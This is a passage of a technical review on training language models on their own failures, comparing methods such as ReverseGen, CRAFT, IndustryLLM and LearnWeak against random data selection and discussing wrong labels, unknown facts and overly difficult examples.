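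Rewarding a proposer for the target model's failures can also encourage bad questions, because a model is likely to fail a question that makes no sense. Li, Gao and colleagues therefore use GPT-4o mini to remove invalid questions. They also add "None" as an option to multiple-choice questions, and it is the correct answer in one of their published examples. That question asks for the result of substituting one cubic polynomial into another, which has degree nine, but every other option is a cubic. The target model gave inconsistent answers, which could be due to the set of options as much as to a gap in its algebra.

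The researchers also trained target models on instructions from a proposer that had not received the failure training, to measure what the search for failures adds.

- **Safety:** The proposer looked for requests that drew harmful responses, and the target model learned to answer them safely. With the smaller of two proposers, the average rate of harmful responses on three test sets fell from 10.9% to 0.8%. Without the failure training it still fell to 2.2%, so ordinary examples accounted for most of the improvement. The target model wrote its own safe responses after a reminder to be safe, which suggests that it needed a better habit more than a new ability.
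- **Honesty:** The target model learned to say that it was unsure about questions it answered inconsistently. The researchers then measured how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score. With 2,448 examples, human-written questions gave 0.701, ReverseGen gave 0.703, and the version without failure training gave 0.685. With 10,000 new examples, the last two rose to 0.763 and 0.729.
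- **Maths:** Failure training made little difference. On GSM8K, the target model scored 80.9% with it and 81.4% without it. On a harder variant of the same test, it scored 59.3% with it and 59.0% without it.

Writing new examples had a practical advantage in the honesty results because the human-written set had only 2,448 examples, while the proposer could keep generating more. The larger quantity nearly made up for the lower quality. With equal numbers of examples, the model trained on ReverseGen's questions answered 44.9% correctly, compared with 48.2% for the model trained on the human-written ones. With 10,000 ReverseGen examples, it reached 48.0%.

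### From a tree of questions to a tree of skills

A developer also has to decide how broadly to describe a weakness. "Bad at maths" is too vague to guide a teacher in writing new examples, while "can't split this gas bill" is so narrow that it leads to near-copies. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree. A language model describes the skill that each question tests, and software groups similar descriptions into branches and sub-branches. On MATH, GPT-4o mini was right 75.1% of the time on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of the time on geometry that uses trigonometry, a difference that an overall maths score would hide.

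EvalTree tests whether a branch is weak by checking if its accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, getting 6 out of 20 questions right is not quite enough evidence, because a model whose true accuracy is 50% would score that low or lower 5.8% of the time. Getting 60 out of 200 right would be overwhelming evidence. A branch counts as a weakness only if its larger sub-branches are weak too, so one bad sub-branch isn't enough to mark all of algebra as weak. EvalTree doesn't correct for running many tests, so some branches may look weak by chance.

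Zeng, Wang and colleagues used the weak branches to decide what new training data to write. On MATH, this data raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as data written from a general description of the subject.

Gupta and colleagues build their tree from grading criteria instead of whole questions. A tree of questions might show that a model struggles to split bills. Criteria such as "reduces the share of the tenant who was away" and "the shares add up to the full amount" can show which part goes wrong. Their method, CRAFT, works as follows:

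1. Take a set of questions with written grading criteria. Gupta and colleagues used 629 finance questions with 10,806 criteria and 532 legal questions with 9,637.
2. Have a language model turn each criterion into a short description of the skill it tests, leaving out details of the particular question.
3. Group similar descriptions into a tree. Existing labels supply the top two levels, and language models help build and name the four below.
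4. Have the target model answer every question, and have a judge model mark each criterion as passed or failed.
5. Calculate a pass rate for each node, meaning each group of skills at any level of the tree.
6. Pick the nodes with low pass rates, at whatever level they occur.
7. Generate 40 new prompts for each weak node, remove near-copies, and have a teacher model write the responses.

Here, a node's pass rate is the share of its criteria that the model's responses meet. A node needs more than 30 criteria to qualify. The search starts with a strict limit on the pass rate and relaxes that limit until it finds enough nodes. When it picks a node, it excludes every node above and below it in the tree, so no criterion counts towards two weaknesses.

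Gupta and colleagues compared CRAFT with EvalTree and with a random baseline, which generated data from randomly chosen questions in the same field. They set a target of 1,000 training examples for each method and kept the training settings and the way of writing responses the same. They tested four models on 13 benchmarks, six in finance and seven in law, that were not used in the diagnosis. These benchmarks used short formats such as multiple choice and classification, while the diagnostic questions required long answers. The table gives the average score in each field.

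| Model | Field | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT | CRAFT's lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | Law | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Law | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Law | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 0.3 |
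| Llama 3.1 8B | Law | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 4.1 |

CRAFT beat the random baseline every time, by 0.3 to 8.4 points and by 3.1 on average. But most of these leads are uncertain. Gupta and colleagues ran each trained model on the benchmarks several times and reported the standard deviation. In five of the eight rows, the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages overlap. The exceptions are Qwen3 4B in finance and Llama in both fields. These ranges also leave out the variation between training runs, since they come from repeated answers by the same trained model.

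The averages can also hide large losses. With CRAFT, Qwen3 8B's finance average was 1.0 point higher than with random data. Its average was 8.0 points higher on the three classification benchmarks, which cover topics such as market sentiment, but 6.2 points lower on the three that involve reading financial documents. On FinanceBench, which asks questions about company filings, it scored 12.7% with CRAFT and 21.8% with random data, so the random data would have been better for someone who needed a model to analyse filings. Gupta and colleagues don't report scores for the untuned models, so we can't tell whether CRAFT made Qwen worse at FinanceBench or just improved it less.

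The random baseline leaves out both the tree and the targeting of weak nodes, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The tree could help without any targeting, because writing 40 prompts for each of about 25 skills spreads the examples widely, while random sampling may keep returning to the same common topics. To separate the two effects, the researchers could build the same tree, pick nodes at random and write 40 prompts for each.

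EvalTree's results add to the doubt. EvalTree also targets weak nodes, yet it beat the random baseline by only 0.7 points on average and scored below it in three of the eight rows. Gupta and colleagues take CRAFT's lead over EvalTree as evidence that criteria are a better basis for diagnosis than whole questions. That seems plausible and, if so, targeting weaknesses helps only when the diagnosis is precise enough.

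In another experiment with Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues picked the weakest nodes from a single level of the tree, either the finest level or the one above it, instead of searching all levels. In finance, all four resulting averages were well above the random baseline's. In law, all four were below it, and Llama's lowest was 40.1, compared with 46.9 for random data. CRAFT's own average for Qwen3 4B in law was 50.4 in this set of results and 53.0 in another, so small differences mean little, but Llama's drop is too large to dismiss. It suggests that training on a model's measured weaknesses can be worse than training on random examples if the developer describes those weaknesses at the wrong level of detail.

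## Does targeting failures beat choosing at random?

Choosing examples at random takes no search, and a random sample already contains some of the examples that a model fails on. If the model fails on 30% of a dataset, about 7,500 of 25,000 randomly chosen examples will be failures. A targeted set therefore has to outperform a random set that already includes failures, and by enough to justify the search.

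### What a fair test needs

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on 1,000 instructions that the model failed and another copy on 1,000 random instructions. If the first copy does better, the targeting of failures is only one possible reason, and a fair test has to rule out the others.

- Both sets should have the same number of examples and of tokens. If the failed instructions need long answers, 1,000 of them could amount to twice as much training text.
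- The same person or model should write the responses for both sets. Otherwise the test may only show that GPT-4 writes better responses than the dataset had.
- The test questions should be new. A model trained on near-copies of the test will do well whether or not it has learned the skill.
- The developer should draw several random sets, because luck matters. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, trained Qwen2 7B on five random sets of 10,000 examples from the same pool. Its average benchmark score ranged from 57.0 to 59.3. For Llama 3 8B the range was 51.6 to 54.0.
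- Nothing except the targeting should differ. If only the targeted set goes through a quality filter, for example, the filter could explain the gain.

Few published comparisons meet all of these conditions. The MoDS ablation used k-center picks instead of random ones, and CRAFT's random baseline lacked both the targeting and the tree of skills.

### The IndustryLLM comparison

*IndustryLLM* (Alibaba's Multimodal and Industrial AI Team, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. The team built a 35-billion-parameter model for industrial purchasing, which requires knowledge of things like steel grades and bolt standards. They tested targeting on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model.

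1. A larger Qwen model wrote about 120,000 questions based on 400,000 industrial documents, and cleaning left about 113,000. The answer to each question appears in its source document.
2. The small model answered every question eight times, or sixteen times if its score was close to the cut-off.
3. A judge model graded the answers from 0 to 5 and named their main fault.
4. A question counted as a weakness if the average grade was low and the main fault was a gap in knowledge. About 34,000 questions (30.1%) qualified.
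5. The team drew 25,000 questions from the weaknesses and another 25,000 uniformly from all the questions, each with an answer from the teacher model.
6. It then trained three copies of the small model, one on documents only, one with the uniform questions added and one with the weakness questions added. The documents-only copy got extra text, so that all three saw the same number of tokens.

All three copies started from the weights the team had tested for weaknesses. The training was the final stage of pretraining rather than instruction tuning. The small model had already seen the source documents, so the questions could help it retrieve facts but gave it no new ones.

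| Result on 5,000 held-out questions | Documents only | Uniform questions | Weakness questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, 0 to 5 | 2.159 | 2.206 | 2.217 |
| Average log-probability of the reference answer | −1.8189 | −1.7417 | −1.7304 |

Adding uniform questions raised the judge's score by 0.047, and using weakness questions instead raised it by another 0.011. So about four-fifths of the total gain came from adding questions and answers of any kind. Measured by log-probability, the share was 87%, and the targeted copy gave each token of the reference answer about 1% more probability than the uniform copy did.

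Head-to-head comparisons favour targeting more. The targeted copy won 54.6% of its comparisons with the documents-only copy, while the uniform copy won 50.9%. The targeted copy also won 51.6% of its comparisons with the uniform copy. If the questions are independent and there were no ties, that is a little over two standard errors above 50%, so luck in the choice of test questions probably doesn't explain it. But the team trained each copy only once, and a difference this small could disappear in a second training run.

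The overlap between the sets also shrinks the difference. About 30% of the uniform questions should be weaknesses too, and the team expects the two sets to share about a fifth of their questions. If the benefit is proportional to the number of weakness questions, the gap over a set with none would be about 0.011 / 0.7 ≈ 0.016, which is still tiny on a five-point scale.

The gain may be larger than average on questions that test the model's weaknesses. The documents-only copy scored 2.159, close to the average of 2.17 for the whole pool, so most of the held-out questions were probably not weaknesses. The team doesn't report separate scores for those that were. It later used targeting for the full-size model, without a random baseline at that scale.

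### Do the failures have to be the model's own?

A comparison with random data can show that training on failures helps, but not that the failures have to be the model's own. The questions that one model fails may be hard for every model. If so, they could beat random questions for any model, and developers could all share one list of hard questions. To test this, researchers have to compare data targeted at the model's own failures with data targeted in the same way at another model's failures.

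*Learn from Weaknesses* (Kim, Kim and Hwang, 2026) targets failures in computer-use agents, models that operate software by viewing screenshots, clicking and typing. Its method, LearnWeak, trains a small agent for one application at a time. The small agent and a 32-billion-parameter teacher agent attempt the same tasks, starting with ten that the researchers wrote. A task counts as a failure only if the small agent fails and the teacher succeeds, which removes most impossible tasks. GPT-5-mini summarises the failures and writes new tasks, some based on the summary and some that explore other features. After five rounds, the small agent learns to prefer the teacher's action wherever the two chose differently.

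The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each agent completed in four applications.

| Agent | Failures used | Calc | Impress | VLC | VS Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-7B | None (no extra training) | 11.9 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 51.3 | 31.9 |
| OpenCUA-7B | EvoCUA-8B's | 9.9 | 27.5 | 45.1 | 50.7 | 33.3 |
| OpenCUA-7B | Its own | 19.2 | 36.9 | 47.1 | 62.3 | 41.4 |
| EvoCUA-8B | None (no extra training) | 28.1 | 37.7 | 45.7 | 51.3 | 40.7 |
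| EvoCUA-8B | OpenCUA-7B's | 39.0 | 43.3 | 47.1 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
| EvoCUA-8B | Its own | 41.1 | 50.4 | 56.9 | 72.5 | 55.2 |

OpenCUA gained 9.4 points from its own failures and only 1.4 from EvoCUA's. EvoCUA gained 14.5 from its own and 10.1 from OpenCUA's, so most of its improvement didn't depend on whose failures they were. Its VS Code score was even slightly higher with OpenCUA's failures. (The percentages match 23 tasks tried three times each, which would make the difference one success in 69 attempts.)

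The failures of a third agent, UI-TARS, were less useful. Training on them lowered both agents' Calc scores, and EvoCUA's Impress score fell from 37.7 to 31.2. UI-TARS is much weaker than EvoCUA in these applications, so many of its failures were probably on tasks that EvoCUA could already do.

This is the most direct evidence that a model's own failures are the best guide, but the experiment is small. The training sets for EvoCUA had 22 to 52 recorded attempts per application. A stronger agent also fails fewer tasks, so EvoCUA's failures may have given OpenCUA less to train on. And if the rejected actions also came from EvoCUA, OpenCUA would have learned to avoid mistakes it doesn't make.

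LearnWeak also did much better than untargeted data, but its training method was different as well. With the same number of recorded attempts, EvoCUA averaged 46.5 after training on a sample from AgentNet, a human-checked collection. It averaged 45.7 with OS-Genesis, which generates tasks without using failures and applies ordinary supervised training. When Kim and colleagues used ordinary supervised training on LearnWeak's data, the average was 45.5. Most of LearnWeak's lead therefore seems to depend on its training objective, which corrects only the parts of an action that went wrong.

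One experiment in the paper should isolate the effect of targeting. Without the report on weaknesses, the average score fell from 55.2 to 45.7. But another table gives the same scores in all four applications for a different change, which was to keep every task the teacher completed, whether or not the small agent failed it. A second row of scores is duplicated in the same way. At least one table is probably mislabelled, so we can't tell which change caused the drop.

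### Three studies of choosing from existing data

Three larger studies tested methods for selecting instruction data against random choice. They are Diddee and Ippolito's *Chasing Random* (2024), a paper by Xia and colleagues subtitled "Random Selection is Almost All You Need", and the later *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. None of them tested a method that grades the target model's own answers, as MoDS does. The closest were IFD (the self-guided score) and methods that pick examples with a high loss.

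| Study | Pool | Examples chosen | Methods besides random choice | Closest to failure-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diddee and Ippolito | Four pools, from 15,000 to 196,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 4 | IFD |
| Xia and colleagues | One of over 1 million and one of about 440,000 | 10,000 and 50,000 | 6 | IFD, high loss |
| *Large-Scale Data Selection* | 200,000 and 5.8 million | 10,000 to 2.5 million | 7 | IFD, high perplexity |

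Diddee and Ippolito tuned the original LLaMA 7B in more than 60 set-ups and found no method that beat random choice on every benchmark. On AlpacaEval, which uses a chatbot judge, only DEITA consistently beat random choice. DEITA scores examples for quality and skips those too similar to ones it has already picked. IFD was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples from Dolly, a set written by people, but the worst for choosing 10,000. The benchmark mattered as much as the method. Judged on MMLU alone, random choice came last, but it was competitive on the average of seven tests.

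The study also tested "strict random" sets, drawn only from examples that none of the methods had picked. These mostly did worse than everything else. So the methods find useful examples, but ordinary random choice includes enough of them to compete. It also costs far less. Computing IFD scores for Alpaca cost about $111 in rented hardware, while training on the whole dataset cost about $16.

Xia and colleagues found that IFD did worse than all five random draws for both of their models on OpenHermes, the larger pool. It averaged 55.1 for Qwen and 48.7 for Llama. Picking the examples with the highest loss did even worse, averaging 54.0 and 47.6. Grouping similar examples first and then picking the highest-loss ones from every group raised the averages to 57.2 and 52.5, within the range of the random draws.

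On the other pool, of real conversations with ChatGPT, a few methods did slightly better than the best random draw. None of the six was significantly better than random choice on either pool, but the significance test was probably weak. It combined scores from benchmarks with very different averages, such as 82% on school maths and 36% on following precise instructions, so a real gain of one or two points would have been hard to detect. The researchers left out MoDS and other methods that need an external scoring model as too expensive for a million examples.

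In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, a method called RDS+ clearly performed best. The developer supplies sample questions for the skills the model should have, and RDS+ picks the training examples most similar to them, based on the target model's internal representations. Llama 2 7B averaged 50.9 on seven tests after training on 326,000 examples that RDS+ picked from the pool of 5.8 million. It averaged 47.5 with a random set balanced across the source datasets, 36.6 with the highest-perplexity examples and 35.7 with examples selected by IFD.

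IFD's average combines very different results. IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, which uses a chatbot as the judge, compared with 43.2 for the random set, but it scored only 17.0 on a reading test where the random set scored 87.9. Early studies relied heavily on chatbot judges, which may be why IFD did so well in them.

RDS+ doesn't check whether the model fails the sample questions, so its success shows that a developer who knows what the model will be used for can beat random choice without knowing what the model gets wrong. None of these studies tested whether keeping only the sample questions that the model fails would improve the results.

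### Comparisons from 2026

More recent work on data selection has mostly found similar results, though little of it selects data by where a model fails. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests a method that searches for good combinations of selection steps. The method beat the best alternative by 0.9 to 2.9 points on reasoning tests. For the smallest of the three models, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the best alternative was a random sample.

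In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers ranked 62,562 reasoning examples by how well structured the reasoning was. They predicted that training on the top 15,607 would beat training on a random set of the same size by more than 2 points, but the difference was only 0.5. Training on the top examples gave an average score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random set. Training on all the examples also gave 69.5.

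*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* reports a more encouraging result. It ranks instructions by how much the target model's answers to each one differ. Over five runs, training on the top 10,000 of 52,000 examples gave much better results than training on 10,000 from the middle or end of the ranking. Disagreement between answers isn't the same as failure, but the result suggests that a model's answers contain useful information about what to train it on.

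Pandia and colleagues offer an explanation for the strength of random choice, which is that it covers the whole pool. They sort the examples into groups of similar ones and compare the share of each group in the pool, $P(j)$, with its share in the selected set, $Q(j)$. With $M(j)$ as the average of the two, their measure is

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P(j)\log\frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q(j)\log\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}.$$

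A coverage score of 0 means the chosen set has the same mix as the pool, and the maximum is about 0.69. Suppose a pool is 80% emails and 20% bill-splitting. A random sample scores close to 0. If the model fails mostly at bill-splitting, a set chosen from its failures might be 20% emails and 80% bill-splitting, which scores 0.19. Random choice had the best coverage, meaning the lowest score, in all of the paper's comparisons.

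By this measure, a failure-driven set has poor coverage by design. Whether that does harm depends on the test. Pandia and colleagues tested each model on questions from the same dataset that supplied its training pool, which favours a training set with the same mix of questions as the pool. A landlord who only needs help with bills would prefer the failure-driven set.

They also built a method that takes one example from each group. It roughly matched random choice on three narrow sets of multiple-choice questions, but on Tülu 3, a varied mixture of instruction data, it beat every other method when the selection was small. A developer can therefore do better than random choice without looking at failures, so a failure-driven method should also be compared with a well-spread sample.

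### Why the results disagree

Weak baselines explain many of the early successes, such as MoDS beating the full Alpaca dataset. Diddee and Ippolito found that random subsets often beat the full dataset too, so beating it is weak evidence that a selection method works. The 2026 re-test of MoDS suggested that the advantage of selection also shrinks when the data pool is cleaner.

Xia and colleagues put more weight on the size of the pool. The methods they tested had beaten random choice on the smaller pools in the original papers, but mostly did not beat it on a pool of a million examples from many sources. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Diddee and Ippolito saw the same inconsistency with pools as small as 15,000 examples.

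How much the number of examples matters depends on how common the failures are. If a model fails a share $p$ of the pool, a targeted set contains at most $1/p$ times as many failures as a random set of the same size. In the IndustryLLM comparison, $p$ was about 0.3, so targeting could include at most about 3.3 times as many weakness questions. For a skill that makes up 1% of the pool and that the model always fails, the limit is 100 times. A random set of 1,000 would contain about 10 examples of that skill, which may be too few to learn from, while a random set of 100,000 would contain about 1,000. Targeting should therefore help most with rare weaknesses and small training sets. However, rare weaknesses are also harder to identify, because false alarms make up a larger share of the low scores.

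A narrow goal also seems to help. LearnWeak trains for one application at a time, and RDS+ starts from sample questions for the skills it is meant to improve. *Train on Validation (ToV)* also selects for a known target, and it lowered test loss more than random choice did. General instruction-following has no such target, and a method that improves one part of it can easily damage another, as IFD did with reading. But a narrow goal isn't enough by itself, since IndustryLLM had one and its gain from targeting was still tiny.

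A target that works well for one model and data pool can be too narrow for another. Llama 2 averaged 50.4 when RDS+ selected its fine-tuning data using only questions from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat requests. That was almost as good as using questions for all seven skills. With Llama 3.1 and a newer pool, the same method averaged 67.3, far below the 74.7 from a random set. A developer who selects data to match a list of failures could get similarly poor results if the list comes from an unrepresentative set of questions.

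The remaining difference is what the methods measure. IFD and high loss are unreliable signs of failure, so their poor results are stronger evidence against those scores than against failure-driven selection. IndustryLLM and LearnWeak tested whether the model could do the task, and both found some benefit from targeting failures. The benefit was small in the better-controlled experiment and large in the one where the training method also changed.

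A developer can combine targeted and untargeted examples. ToV adds random examples to its highest-scoring ones, and LearnWeak writes some of its tasks without using the report on weaknesses. This limits the damage if the diagnosis is wrong.

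## Which failures can fine-tuning not repair?

More training examples help with only some failures, so when a model fails an instruction, the developer has to work out why. The example may be wrong or impossible to answer. The model may lack a fact, or the task may be too hard for it. Or the model may have the ability but use it unreliably. Running the same instruction many times helps to tell these causes apart.

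| Cause | Invented example | Likely result of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or ill-posed example | Work out 15% of £80 (reference response: "£15") | The model keeps answering £12, and the grader marks it wrong every time |
| Missing knowledge | Name the company that supplies gas to 14 Mill Lane | Many different guesses, none of them right |
| Task too hard | Find the cheapest repair schedule for 40 flats | Every attempt fails, even with all the information in the prompt |
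| Unreliable ability | Split the gas bill when one tenant was away | 12 right and 8 wrong |

Adding more examples is clearly justified only when the model has an ability but uses it unreliably. The model can already split the bill correctly, so training only has to make it do so more often. In the other cases, training on the failed example without changing it may achieve nothing or make the model worse.

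### How wrong references pile up

Suppose 300 of a dataset's 10,000 examples have wrong reference responses, and a developer counts every disagreement with the reference as a failure. If the model fails on 20% of the 9,700 correctly labeled examples (1,940) and disagrees with all 300 wrong references, the developer selects 2,240 examples. About 13% of those have wrong references, compared with 3% of the full dataset.

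If a share $e$ of the references is wrong and the model fails a share $f$ of the rest, the share of wrong references among the failures is

$$\frac{e}{e + f(1 - e)}.$$

As with a scorer's false alarms, the share of wrong examples among those picked grows as the model improves. If the model fails on only 5% of the good examples, the developer picks 785 examples, and 38% of them are wrong.

MoDS avoids much of this problem, because its reward model should give an answer of £12 a good score regardless of the reference response. The problem is worse for methods that use the loss on the reference, an exact match with it, or a judge that grades answers against it.

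Some questions have no right answer. *SwS*, which generates new maths problems from a model's failures, includes one about a triangle in which D is the midpoint of side BC but BD is 3 longer than DC. No such triangle exists, yet the problem came with the answer 15/2, which the model never gave.

Whether 13% is too much depends on how well fine-tuning tolerates errors. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in four fields and varied the share that were wrong. A language model graded the answers to about 100 new questions in each field. The table shows how many answers it rated poor or dangerous when the training errors were obvious.

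| Wrong training examples | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

By this measure, 13% would do little visible damage. Ouyang and colleagues claim in their abstract that 10% to 25% wrong data "dramatically" degrades performance, but these figures don't support that. The number of finance answers rated excellent did fall sharply, from 89 without fine-tuning to 16 with 10% wrong data. But it was 14 with 25% wrong data, so the errors may not have caused the drop. Another possible cause is that the training responses were plainer than GPT-4o's own. The researchers didn't fine-tune a model on fully correct data, which would have settled this.

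*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) also found that removing or correcting wrong responses made little difference, although the commercial models that wrote them were already mostly accurate. These results are reassuring about errors scattered among many good examples, but less so about errors that all concern one skill. If a faulty script produced every percentage answer in the dataset, a model that is good at percentages would fail those examples, and training on them would teach it the script's mistake.

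### Subtracting the loss that training can't remove

Choosing examples by high loss can greatly reduce accuracy when some labels are wrong. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers by repeatedly drawing a large batch of examples and using only the tenth with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this reached a final accuracy of 90%, compared with 87% for random choice. When they made 10% of the labels wrong, random choice still reached 85%, but choosing by high loss reached only 28%. With a tenth of the labels wrong and only a tenth of each batch used, mislabelled examples could make up most of the training data.

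Their remedy is to subtract the loss of a second model, trained on separate held-out data. If $D_t$ is the data that the main model has trained on so far and $D_{\text{ho}}$ is the held-out data, they pick the examples with the highest reducible loss:

$$L[y \mid x; D_t] - L[y \mid x; D_{\text{ho}}].$$

A wrong label has a high loss under both models, because nothing in the held-out data would lead the second model to predict it, so the two losses mostly cancel. The same reasoning applies to these instruction-tuning examples, whose losses are invented.

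| Example | Loss of target model | Loss of held-out model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the days of the week | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Split the gas bill | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 15% of £80, with the answer "£15" | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Gas supplier at 14 Mill Lane | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Ranking the examples by loss alone would put the gas supplier and the wrong percentage first. Under reducible loss, the gas bill comes first, because a model trained on other examples learned to predict its answer, which suggests that the target model could too.

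The formula comes from asking which example would most improve predictions on the held-out data. Write $p(\text{ho})$ for the probability that a model gives to the held-out answers. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(\text{ho} \mid D_t, (x, y)) = \log p(\text{ho} \mid D_t) + L[y \mid x; D_t] - L[y \mid x; D_t, D_{\text{ho}}].$$

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so only the difference between the losses matters. Computing the last term exactly would require retraining the second model after every step. Mindermann and colleagues instead train it once, on the held-out data alone, and often use a much smaller model. These shortcuts change the choice of examples considerably. On a simple dataset of handwritten digits, the final ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the ranking from the most exact version they could compute.

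The method still worked well when some labels were wrong. It reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web images with many wrong labels, it needed about an eighteenth as many training steps to reach the best accuracy that random selection achieved.

But *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that a developer has to train the second model, run it over the whole training set and score extra candidates for every batch. Reducible loss also tends to skip correct examples of rare skills, because the held-out data contains few of them. In one of Mindermann and colleagues' tests, it picked somewhat fewer examples from rare classes than random selection did. A developer who wants to fix a rare weakness would need to include many examples of it in the held-out set.

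### Facts the model never learned

A model can't deduce which company supplies gas to 14 Mill Lane; it has to have seen the fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when fine-tuning data contains such facts. They gave PaLM 2-S, a Google model, short factual questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" They asked each question with ten prompts, and took the model's top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt.

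They sorted the questions into four categories by the results, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each category, with the same number of examples. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on new questions of all kinds.

| Category | Model's answers before training | Share of questions | Accuracy at best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer always right | 24% | 40.5 | 40.0 |
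| MaybeKnown | Top answer sometimes right | 23% | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | Only some random samples right | 17% | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Natural mixture | All of the above | 100% | 43.5 | 41.8 |

MaybeKnown facts, the closest match to an unreliable ability, gave the best results. Training on them instead of HighlyKnown facts raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions from 60.1% to 69.9% and hardly changed accuracy on HighlyKnown ones. Training on WeaklyKnown facts gave worse results than training on facts the model already knew well, so an occasional correct answer isn't enough to make an example useful.

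Training on Unknown facts for 50 passes did the most harm. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell to 55.8%, from 95.6% at the best stopping point. The model also answered only 3.2% of new Unknown questions correctly, so learning some missing facts did almost nothing to help it with others.

The harm grew with the number of new facts the model had learned. Gekhman and colleagues summarised this in a simple equation, where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the training set:

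$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u.$$

If half of the examples are unknown, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% once it has learned everything. Unknown facts take much longer to learn, so stopping early avoids most of the damage.

Selecting questions by failure makes the mix worse. Suppose a developer asks the model each question once, takes its top answer, and keeps the questions it gets wrong. If the model gets half of the MaybeKnown questions wrong, Unknown ones rise from 36% of all the questions to 56% of the selection, while the useful MaybeKnown ones fall from 23% to 18%.

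Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know", using a dataset in which half of the facts were unknown. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of new questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the original answers. When a model fails because it lacks a fact, training it to say "I don't know" may be more useful than training it on the answer.

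Later work has looked for the cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that after learning a new fact, a model becomes more likely to give the same answer in unrelated contexts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that new facts interfere with similar facts the model already stores. They taught a small Qwen model 10,000 invented places and their countries. Accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by 10.3 points when the invented names sounded like real cities (e.g. "Bergadena"), but by only 2.1 points when they were random codes. With a million facts, the drop was 39 points for city-like names and at most 4 for codes.

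They also found a way to teach new facts with much less harm. In their main experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Self-distillation, which adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier, frozen copy, reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts. They also tried updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between words. This version kept its high accuracy on known facts and learned the question format, but it learned almost none of the new facts.

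Both methods also helped with ordinary instruction tuning. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca and measured how far its factual accuracy fell from the highest level reached in any run.

| Training method | Preferred answers on AlpacaEval | Fall in factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 1.7 points |
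| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 0.9 points |

Fine-tuning can add missing facts, but the developer has to supply each one and take extra care to preserve the facts the model already has. If the missing facts are in a document, putting the document in the prompt is often simpler.

### Examples that are too hard

A model can also have all the information and still be unable to do the task. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment: The Hidden Risks of Difficult Examples*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such difficult examples makes a model worse. Their evidence comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and not from instruction tuning. ReverseGen's proposer is also trained with DPO.

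To measure difficulty, they split the data in half, trained a model on each half and computed its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged each example's losses. A high loss means a model trained on similar data still doesn't favour the preferred response. The ranking was stable, since models from different families learned the examples in much the same order.

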